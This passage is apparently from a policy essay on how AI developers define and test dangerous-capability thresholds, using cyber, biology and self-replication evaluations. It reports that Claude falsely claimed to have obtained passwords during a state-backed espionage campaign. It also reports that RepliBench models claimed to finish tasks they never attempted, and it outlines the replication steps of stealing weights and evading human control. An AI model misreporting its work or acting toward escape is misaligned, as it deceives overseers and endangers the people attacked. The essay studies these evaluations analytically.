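Simulations also leave out some features of real tasks. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that its cyber ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. It therefore could not say for sure whether a model that had completed one of its ranges could attack a well-defended system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that real tasks often have fuzzy objectives and outcomes that are hard to measure. A simulated task usually has a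 clear goal, and the evaluators know when the model has reached it.

Luck can also make a simulation understate the danger. Suppose a model succeeds against one target in a hundred, and each attempt is independent. It would fail all ten runs of a test about 90% of the time, but an attacker who used it against a hundred targets would have a 63% chance of getting into at least one.

Evaluators can correct both faults by adding defenders and running the test more often. They can't correct a short quiz to test whether a model can plan and recover over many steps, because the quiz would no longer be short. They could try to measure this integration of skills on harmless work of the same length, such as a large software project, but they would then have to assume that it carries over to the dangerous task. The argument therefore applies both to how a threshold is defined and to what triggers it.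 A threshold that lists only separate skills leaves out an ability the task requires, and adding that ability to the list means testing something close to a whole task.

### Nobody has to identify the bottleneck first

Testing component skills requires guessing the bottleneck in advance, which isn't necessary in a threat simulation. The guess could be wrong. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, experts agree that thinking up new biological threats is a bottleneck, but a model that fails a test of this skill could still help in ways nobody has tested.

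Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal money or passwords, may be a real example. Researchers showed that language models could write effective phishing emails, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in attacks in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An industry group that tracks phishing recorded a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the criminals. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately make their messages suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, researchers who tested how convincingly models write may have tested the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda admit that criminals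 might have been slow to adopt the technology.

Experts and laypeople also disagree about how much practical skill matters in biology. Righetti writes that learning basic laboratory technique from experienced scientists often takes months. A reader who had learned to use a pipette as a high-school intern replied that this was "a very thin line of defense". The organisers of a start-to-finish trial wouldn't have to decide who was right before they began. This argument is mainly about triggers, but it also applies to definitions that specify a bottleneck, such as Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

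Whole-task tests still depend on some guesses. Organisers who give every participant a laboratory assume that getting one is not the main obstacle. Some sceptics think it is, and Ho and Berg quote virologists who say that these laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

The tests are also slow and expensive. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from a biosecurity group that writes such tests, estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and that a large enough laboratory study costs millions. Suppose that 5% of novices would succeed without a model and 10% with one. A trial would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, and a smaller trial could easily miss it. At Righetti's figure of $50,000 per participant,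 the participants alone would cost more than $43 million.

Developers don't have to repeat such a trial for every model, though. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using these studies periodically to assess the general level of risk, and Ho and Berg mention an interval of six months. A reader of SecureBio's essay pointed out that a positive result remains valid if later models are at least as capable. Because a negative result becomes outdated as soon as a better model appears, whole-task trials are better suited to establishing that a danger exists than to clearing each new model. SecureBio also proposes recording where a model helped or misled the participants and writing inexpensive questions to test later models on the same points.

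### Alarms that people believe

Component tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score, because the results can then hide large differences between models. Ho and Berg found that by June 2025, models were close to the maximum on two of the three most common biology benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026), many of the benchmarks first used to compare OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios for its July article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He thought that the field was testing "the most bare bones fundamentals" and was far from measuring whether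 a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

A developer that uses such a test as a trigger may raise an alarm that few people take seriously. Anthropic had hoped that crossing its thresholds would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it admitted that its uncertainty about the results made for "a weak external case". Karnofsky, who led the work on the company's new policy, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he expected the company to stay for a long time in a "grey zone" where it could prove neither low nor high risk. He thought that if it slowed down alone in that zone, the move would "mostly be seen as crying wolf".

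Righetti had warned in 2024 that models might match experts on all the existing tests by 2025 or 2026 while decision-makers still found the evidence "too flimsy" to justify expensive measures. He cites Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Reasonable people would find it harder to reject a trial in which untrained people made a virus with a model's help and a similar group without the model failed.

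This argument is entirely about triggers, and its point about ceilings is the weaker half. Researchers can write harder component tests, and new exploit benchmarks exposed the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Whole-task tests also reach ceilings. AISI expected ranges without defences to become too easy to tell models apart.

A whole-task result might not convince everyone either. Righetti doesn't know whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%. SecureBio warns that people worried about semi-experts might dismiss a trial with novices. Righetti therefore wants developers and decision-makers to agree on the tests before anyone knows the results. Ho and Berg found the evidence weak, but they think the sceptics may be asking for too much. They considered Anthropic largely justified in taking precautions because it could not rule out the danger.

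A threshold that requires a model to complete the whole task also has a timing problem. It can be met only once such a model exists, so the most convincing test may come too late. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that would come early enough to prevent significant risk and late enough to win support for global action.

Advocates can answer that a capable model inside a company is not yet a danger to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". A developer that finishes the whole-task test before release still has time to add safeguards. This is a good answer when the concern is misuse by novices, who have no access to the model before release. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that misuse by people with few resources typically becomes a significant concern only after wide release. But it makes exceptions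 for models that might take unexpected actions on their own or deceive their testers, and for models whose weights a sophisticated adversary might steal during training. In these cases the harm could begin before release, and perhaps before the developer has finished the test.

Evaluators can get an earlier warning by giving partial credit for progress through a difficult task. The Forum reports that some developers have begun to explore this. A developer could then still define its danger threshold as the complete attack, but strengthen its safeguards when a model gets halfway. To decide which half matters, it would again need to know where the bottleneck is.

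## The case for thresholds on component skills

The main argument for setting thresholds on component skills is that a model can make serious harm possible without completing the whole task, because people, ordinary software and other models can do the steps it can't. This view starts from the step that stops attackers, because that step determines which part of an attack matters.

Suppose an attack has ten steps and a criminal group can do all but one. A model that can do only the missing step would let the group complete the attack, while a model that can do only the other nine would save the group time but leave it unable to finish. Yet a whole-task test with partial credit would give the first model at most one point out of ten and the second model nine, ranking the more dangerous model far below the less dangerous one.

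But the ranking depends on who the attacker is. A novice who could manage only the tenth step would get all the help they need from the second model and none from the first. A component threshold therefore has to specify an actor as well as a skill.

Another AI model can also supply the missing skill. Researchers have found that models testers judge safe individually can do harm in combination.

Component thresholds also tend to give earlier warning. Models usually gain some of the skills a task needs before they can combine them all, so they are likely to cross a threshold on one of those skills before they cross one on the whole task. Short tests of single skills are also practical to run on every new model.

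### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The most prominent real example is a series of break-ins that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them, or four by VentureBeat's count.

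Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, exploiting flaws and sorting stolen data. It based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. People contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort, choosing the targets, approving the move from exploring a network to breaking into it, and deciding which data to take. In a shorter account, Anthropic described "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" for people in each campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval.

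If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. Similarly, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, thought the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. But people built the software that divided up the work and passed it to Claude, which he said was the hardest part. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's estimate of human effort includes that work.

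People also had to check Claude's findings, because it often overstated them and occasionally made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A threshold that required a model to complete an attack alone would have placed Claude below the line throughout the campaign, even though the group was using it to steal data. This illustrates the missing-steps argument. The campaign gives less support to a threshold on a single expert skill, because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools and put most of its own development work into connecting them. A developer watching only for new kinds of exploit would probably have missed the danger too. Claude's main contribution was a large amount of competent labour. Of the published thresholds, OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity,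 which refers to bottlenecks "to scaling cyber operations", comes closest to describing that contribution.

Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the company had published none of the technical traces that would let others recognise the attack, and that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get a model to do things nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The day after publishing the announcement, Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of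 requests per second. It had made thousands in total, often several per second.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had truly accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done. This doubt matters most for thresholds, because nobody can measure the uplift without that comparison. If people or ordinary tools did more than Anthropic estimated, the campaign still shows people supplying the missing steps, but it is weaker evidence that Claude removed a bottleneck, since a state-backed group could presumably have found ten skilled hackers. Anthropic may be right to warn that less experienced groups could now potentially run attacks like this one, but this group was well resourced and still had to build the hardest part itself.

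### Costing an attack stage by stage

Finding a bottleneck requires evidence about where attackers spend their time and money. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe a method they developed at Google DeepMind for finding bottlenecks. They argue that the main danger of frontier models in cybersecurity is that they could drastically reduce the time, money or expertise needed for stages of an attack that used to demand a lot of it.

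The method uses the attack chain, a standard division of a cyberattack into seven stages. The attacker starts by studying the target, later breaks in, and finally carries out his goal. The researchers first reviewed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, and chose seven representative types of attack, such as phishing and malware.

They then looked for the most costly stages of each type of attack, using detailed records of past breaches and experts' estimates of the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. Next they chose tests for those stages. Finally, evaluators run the tests and estimate how much the model would reduce the attacker's costs. They consider how fast the model works, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and whether it can repeat the work on many targets.

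A made-up example shows why the stages need separate tests. Suppose an attacker spends $10,000 on studying the target, $60,000 on finding and exploiting a flaw, and $30,000 on everything that follows, for a total of $100,000. A model that halves the cost of studying the target saves the attacker 5% of the total, while one that cuts the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw by 90% saves 54%, even if it is useless for everything else.

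Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, using 50 unpublished challenges from Irregular (then called Pattern Labs). Gemini solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and related skills, 30% on developing malicious software, 11% on gathering information and 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages are based on few attempts, and 6.25% could mean a single success in 16. Gemini often made small errors in typing commands, which caused more problems in long tasks, or kept trying slight variations of a plan that had already failed.

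The researchers concluded that Gemini could not give attackers a breakthrough. They also found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected skills such as avoiding detection, where AI showed more promise. A test of a whole attack would have shown that Gemini failed, but would have been much less useful to defenders who wanted to know which stage AI was likely to make easier first.

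Eighteen months later, OpenAI cited the skill that Gemini had been worst at when it judged that Astra had reached Critical. The comparison is rough because the models come from different companies, but a component that looks harmless in one year's tests can become the main concern in the next, so developers would have to keep repeating the tests.

The method also requires judgement. Gemini's scores are success rates, which evaluators still have to convert into hours or money saved. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that quantifying the cost of a stage is subjective and depends on the context.

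### Splitting replication into tasks

UK AISI's *RepliBench* breaks down a different danger, autonomous replication. It uses a version of fault tree analysis, a technique from safety engineering. Engineers start with the failure they fear and ask what would have to happen for it to occur. They then ask the same question about each answer until they reach events small enough to study.

AISI concluded that a replicating system would have to obtain its own weights, install itself on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access to those computers while evading human control. AISI divided these four abilities into 20 families of tasks, with either 65 or 86 individual tasks (its announcement gives both numbers). Evaluators ran the tasks in a sealed-off environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

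AISI tested seven models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when given the hardest version of each. But this score, called pass@10, measures whether a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would score slightly above 50%. The measure makes sense when a model can try again without consequence, but much less sense when a single failure would alert the people trying to stop it.

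The models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as renting computing power from a provider's website. They struggled to set up lasting copies of themselves and to get past realistic protections around their weights. All of them failed the simulated identity check, which was like the ones banks use for new customers.

That failure shows how much a bottleneck depends on who is helping. A model trying to spread by itself would have been stuck at the identity check, but a human accomplice could have passed it for the model. AISI noted that the models would face significant barriers in the financial system "without human enablers". A developer could therefore count the identity check as an obstacle when assessing the risk of a model escaping alone, but not the risk of someone deliberately releasing one.

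AISI presents the results, like those of other component tests, as better evidence that a model can't replicate than that it can. But even failures were sometimes ambiguous. Some models reported finishing tasks they had not attempted, some refused to continue once they noticed the environment was simulated, and others skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. A model that avoids a task might still be able to do it, so evaluators need to know why it failed before they rule out the danger.

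Newer scores are hard to find. TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at 68%, a figure it had not updated for 13 months. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that self-replication abilities were increasing fast, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The old scores are therefore a poor guide to current models. AISI had already expected new image generators to improve results on the identity check.

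A developer could also divide a task by the mental abilities it requires instead of by its steps. A short post on the forum LessWrong, *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, suggests listing 15 to 50 such abilities and asking which dangers each possible combination could enable. Developers could then watch for worrying combinations before a model was able to do anything dangerous. The author spent less than an hour or so on the idea and wondered whether it would be tractable. The number of combinations is discouraging. Even without distinguishing between levels of each ability, 15 abilities can be combined in about 33,000 ways and 50 in about a quadrillion.

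### If experts pick the wrong step

All of these methods need someone to decide which steps matter, and experts can get this wrong, as they may have with phishing. The espionage campaign suggests another possible mistake. Rodriguez and colleagues list vulnerability research, exploit development and sophisticated social engineering (deceiving people to gain access) among the barriers that have kept complex attacks out of most people's reach. But the group that used Claude seems to have needed hours of work more than new techniques.

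Developers can reduce the damage from a wrong guess about which skill is the bottleneck by not relying on just one. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* observes that attackers can usually carry out a threat using any of several combinations of abilities, each with its own minimum requirements. A model poses the risk once it meets all the requirements for any one combination. In the paper's example, the threat is an AI system attacking large corporate networks by itself. A model that can only write targeted phishing messages is irrelevant to that threat, but the risk "changes dramatically" if the model also has basic skills in exploiting flaws and moving through a network.

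To decide whether a model meets a requirement, Irregular tests the skill at increasing levels of difficulty and plots the success rate at each. The model's level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a chosen figure, such as 10%. Evaluators who chose 50% instead would report a lower level for the same model, so they need to consider how often an attacker could tolerate failure.

This approach protects against choosing the wrong bottleneck among known routes, but not against a route that nobody thought of. Adding routes to the list makes a late alarm less likely and an early one more likely. It also moves the component view closer to the whole-task view, because the developer is now testing for a full set of skills. Unlike the whole-task view, however, the component view doesn't require the skills to be in one model, or in a model at all. When a person can supply one of them,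 the developer can remove it from the list of skills the model must have.

### If another bottleneck takes its place

Removing one obstacle often reveals another. In the espionage campaign, once Claude was doing most of the work, people had to spend time checking it for invented findings. In the hypothetical $100,000 attack, the model that cuts the cost of exploitation by 90% brings the total down to $46,000, of which $30,000 is for the work after the break-in. Making exploitation free would save only another $6,000. In economic models of partial automation, too, the tasks that people still have to do limit the gain.

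The objection is stronger for steps that a person either can or can't do. If a novice would fail at two such steps, he will still fail when a model helps him past only the first. A threshold on the first step would then raise the alarm early, perhaps by years.

Defenders of component thresholds can reasonably answer that the attacker in the made-up example still saves $54,000. Cheaper attacks may mean more attacks, even if each one still needs a person. A developer who knows that only one obstacle is left can also focus on testing for it and prepare safeguards in the meantime. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their basket of attacks and their list of bottlenecks because they expect attackers to adapt. These arguments justify preparation and moderate safeguards, but they are much weaker grounds for halting development when a model has acquired one skill out of several.

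### If ordinary skills count as dangerous

Many skills that a harmful task requires are also useful for harmless work. Each request in the espionage campaign looked legitimate on its own, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence afterwards. A developer that removed those skills would also have taken them from the investigators.

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, shows how broad a list of components can become. According to their summary of the same name, the bill would ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to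 20 years in prison.

That much resembles a whole-task threshold with very severe consequences. But the bill would also ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

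Critics object that current systems already have these traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, cites the sponsors' own press release, according to which today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another of the listed traits, and can "automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right about current models, their bill would make it illegal to develop or even possess them. The article adds that people could argue about how much acceleration counts as great, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

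Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of his hopes for medical breakthroughs. The criticism may not trouble the sponsors, since they want to pause work on the most advanced models anyway. But the trait of deceiving humans, taken literally, would cover a program that bluffs at poker. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, called for "a more measured approach". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

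The criticism is strong, but much of it concerns how the bill uses components. The bill treats each trait as sufficient by itself, whereas Irregular would ask whether a model had everything needed for at least one route to the harm. The bill's definition of a precursor, as Reason quotes it, also sets no limit on how much of a trait a model may have. Amazon's cyber threshold is set on a component too, but it focuses on new, high-value vulnerabilities, which excludes most ordinary programming.

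The consequences also differ. If a developer mistakenly decides that a model has a dangerous skill and starts checking the identity of people who want to use that skill, some legitimate users will be delayed or turned away. Under the bill, the same mistake could make possessing the model a crime. A component threshold that leads to modest safeguards can be set early and fairly broadly, but one that leads to a ban needs much better evidence that lacking the skill is what prevents people from causing the harm.

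## The case for thresholds on the modelled risk of a scenario

A developer that finds a dangerous skill in a model still has to estimate how much the skill increases expected harm. On the scenario-risk view, tests of component skills are only inputs to that estimate, and a skill matters only to the extent that it changes the expected harm.

The calculation rests on a product rule. If an attack works only when every step works, its chance of success is the chances of the steps multiplied together, where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

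Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of step 1 × chance of step 2 × … × damage per success

Suppose a gang of extortionists makes 100 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 0.5 chance of getting into the victim's network, then a 0.2 chance of taking control of the main servers, a 0.5 chance of locking the files and a 0.4 chance of getting paid. The gang can expect 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 successes a year.

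If a model raises the gang's chance of taking control of the servers from 0.2 to 0.6, the gang gets 6 successes. If a model instead raises the chance of getting into the network from 0.5 to 1.0, the gang gets only 4. The improvement in getting in is larger in percentage points (50 against 40), but it only doubles the chance of that step, while the other improvement triples the chance of taking control.

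Because no chance can exceed 1, help with taking control of the servers could multiply the gang's successes by up to five, while help with getting in could at most double them. Control of the servers is therefore the bottleneck and the component that most deserves a trigger. But the size of the improvement also matters. A model that raised the chance of taking control only to 0.3 would result in 3 successes, fewer than the model that makes entry certain.

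Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 5 successes a year. If nothing else changes, the gang reaches it when its chance of taking control of the servers rises to 0.5, so a developer could use 0.5 as a component trigger. But if the model also makes entry certain, a 0.25 chance of taking control is enough. A model that improved all four chances by 30% would produce 5.7 successes, with the chance of taking control at only 0.26. A developer that watched only for 0.5 would miss the danger in both cases, which is the best reason for calculating the risk of the whole scenario.

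### From a benchmark score to an estimate of damage

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has published the most detailed version of this approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

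The analysts began by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. From the 560 combinations their categories allowed, they chose nine, favouring attacks that were common in the past, realistic and likely to become easier with AI. The nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies.

They then split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They divide the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' activities into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access. They include a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack.

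Next, the researchers estimate every quantity for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They draw on crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, and an expert reviews each scenario. To check that reviewers were paying attention, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

To add the effect of AI, the analysts use two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. They rank the tasks by difficulty and select five from each. Experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to succeed at a given step if a particular task is the hardest the model can reliably do. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts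 discuss their answers and then estimate again. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), that covered only one step, developing malicious software. The experts were told to assume a 25% chance of success without AI.

Finally, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible annual damage. A developer could then claim, for example, that any model above a certain benchmark score has a 90% chance of pushing expected annual damage past $1 billion, and compare that with a limit.

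### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and that a hypothetical AI system that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks would increase it further. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more successful or more damaging attacks, and in others it came mainly from more attackers. A test of exploit writing can't measure how many more people will attempt an attack.

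Expected damage fell in two scenarios, top-level state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason given was that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the researchers also blamed a flaw in the estimates. The ranges with AI were often narrower than those without it, which removed some of the very costly outcomes that had pulled up the average.

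Human experts made the estimates for one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part each had to make 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The simulated experts predicted the largest increase for amateur phishing, because AI could already write personalised emails and research victims. This assumes that writing and research were what held phishers back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's evidence from 2023 calls that into question, although the models of 2025 were much better.

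Numerical predictions are useful partly because they can turn out to be clearly wrong. Murray and colleagues say that if analysts predict ten times as much damage and the annual statistics show no change, the analysts should review their estimates. A prediction that AI will help attackers "significantly" is too vague to check this way. For now, though, Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact figures to make decisions.

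### Why set the limit on risk?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make the general case in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. One threshold in their example would bar an AI system from raising the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a threshold is set on the harm itself, so a developer can't end up guarding against a harmless ability. It also lets the developer use one unit, such as deaths or dollars, for every kind of danger. Separate capability thresholds for biology and cybersecurity might allow much more risk in one than in the other without anyone noticing.

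A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. Regulators who set one don't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which might soon be out of date, and companies can look for the cheapest way to stay below the limit.

Other industries already set thresholds on modelled risk. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider an annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

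However, engineering alone can't determine the limit, because somebody has to decide how much danger a technology's benefits justify. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to do it. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, they found limits ranging from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The period also matters, because a limit on the harm expected within 12 months would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

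Despite these arguments, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely primarily on capability thresholds, because they consider risk estimates too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions. Companies would define an acceptable level of risk and use it to help set those thresholds. In the extortion example, a developer would start from the limit of 5 successes, work out which combinations of abilities would reach it, and test for them. This is the most practical version of the scenario-risk view, because the developer acts on results it can measure and outsiders can see why it set the thresholds where it did.

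The Frontier Model Forum describes another compromise, the outcome-based threshold. The developer lists outcomes it considers intolerable and the threat scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether a model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. Meta's framework works this way and doesn't require a probability. But this test can miss a model that greatly increases the harm from an attack that is already possible. The extortionists succeed twice a year without AI, so a model that raised this to six would triple the damage without uniquely enabling anything. The Forum says that these assessments should also measure how much risk the model adds, but the developer would again need an estimate to do that.

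### How far to trust the numbers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. Participants worried that dividing a scenario into more and more steps could give "a false sense of accuracy" when the evidence for each step is poor. Because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare against, analysts can check only parts of a risk model, for example by comparing its estimate for one step with the results of a trial in which novices attempt that step.

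Defenders reply that rough numbers are still useful. Two risk models might give different estimates of the annual damage but rank the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most, and experts who publish their numbers can find out exactly where they disagree. These are good reasons to use risk models for choosing safeguards but much weaker reasons to use them for thresholds, because a developer applying a threshold needs to know whether the risk is above or below a particular level.

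The estimates can also be too low or too high. Analysts who model only a few scenarios leave out the risk from all the others, and Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses, which matter most for a threshold on catastrophic harm. But their cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond, so the estimates are too high if safeguards work or defences improve. Jackson and colleagues suggest that anyone setting a threshold may need cautious, upper-end estimates, but that many current methods may produce lower bounds.

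Experts disagree most about the quantities that are hardest to check. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found much more disagreement about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure supplied for a world without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Whether the risk exceeded a limit set between those estimates would depend on which panel was used.

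Some of this disagreement comes from unclear questions. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with panels of simulated experts and traced one persistent gap between the panels to an ambiguous question. When they clarified it, the estimates became consistent. Their panels also predicted AI agents' scores on three cyber benchmarks well, with average errors of about 5 percentage points for the two leading models they used, but this is weak evidence that the panels can predict crime. The simulated and human panels differed most on open-ended counts and distant forecasts, where every panel was least certain.

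Simulated panels are faster than conventional studies of this type, which take three to four months, long enough for a more capable model to appear. However, Jackson and colleagues point out that the method is somewhat circular, because AI systems are estimating how dangerous AI systems are. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, even the limits of using human experts for this purpose remain underexplored.

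### When one change leads to another

The product rule doesn't require the steps to be independent, as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Connections between the other quantities are harder to include. If the extortionists start succeeding three times as often, other gangs may copy them. If the number of attempts then doubles to 200 a year, there will be 12 successes a year instead of 6. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this connection. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat their quantities as independent, which is rarely justified, but that modelling the connections would take a lot of resources. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that could be connected.

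Attackers can also use a different method. Suppose a model doesn't help with any of the gang's four steps, but enables another way of extorting the same victims that works 4% of the time. If the gang tries both methods on each victim and the results are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (0.98 × 0.96), or about 6%. That is as dangerous as tripling its chance of taking control of the servers, but an analyst who modelled only the old method would see no change.

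SaferAI's method includes a formula for alternative routes, but its cyber models follow one main sequence of tactics per scenario to keep the number of estimates manageable. They also favour historically common attacks, which makes new ones easier to miss. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' study generally agreed that analysts should update their models whenever a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption warrants it, without waiting for a scheduled review. However, they doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

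### Estimates that permit a release

A company that is allowed to release a model only if the estimated risk is low has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these estimates gives companies room to get the result they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

This is easy because the chances are multiplied together. The gang with the improved chance of controlling the servers succeeds an estimated six times a year. If the developer's analysts reduce each of the four chances by a fifth, each reduction might look like a reasonable difference of opinion, but together they lower the estimate to about 2.5, well below the limit of 5.

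Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use a variety of outside assessors. A company could also give each step to a different assessor, making it harder for any one of them to steer the total. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop added that an organisation should not audit a developer it has sold services to. Companies would still have an incentive to skew the estimates in their own favour, but they have the same incentive when interpreting a vague capability threshold. Publishing the calculation at least lets critics see which number to challenge.

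### How far developers are from this practice

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and none published probability or severity scores for its threat scenarios. OpenAI, for example, says how many deaths or how much damage would count as severe harm, but not what chance of that harm it would accept. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to expected harm, but the company scored only 10% for describing its risk tolerance because it did not define "severe".

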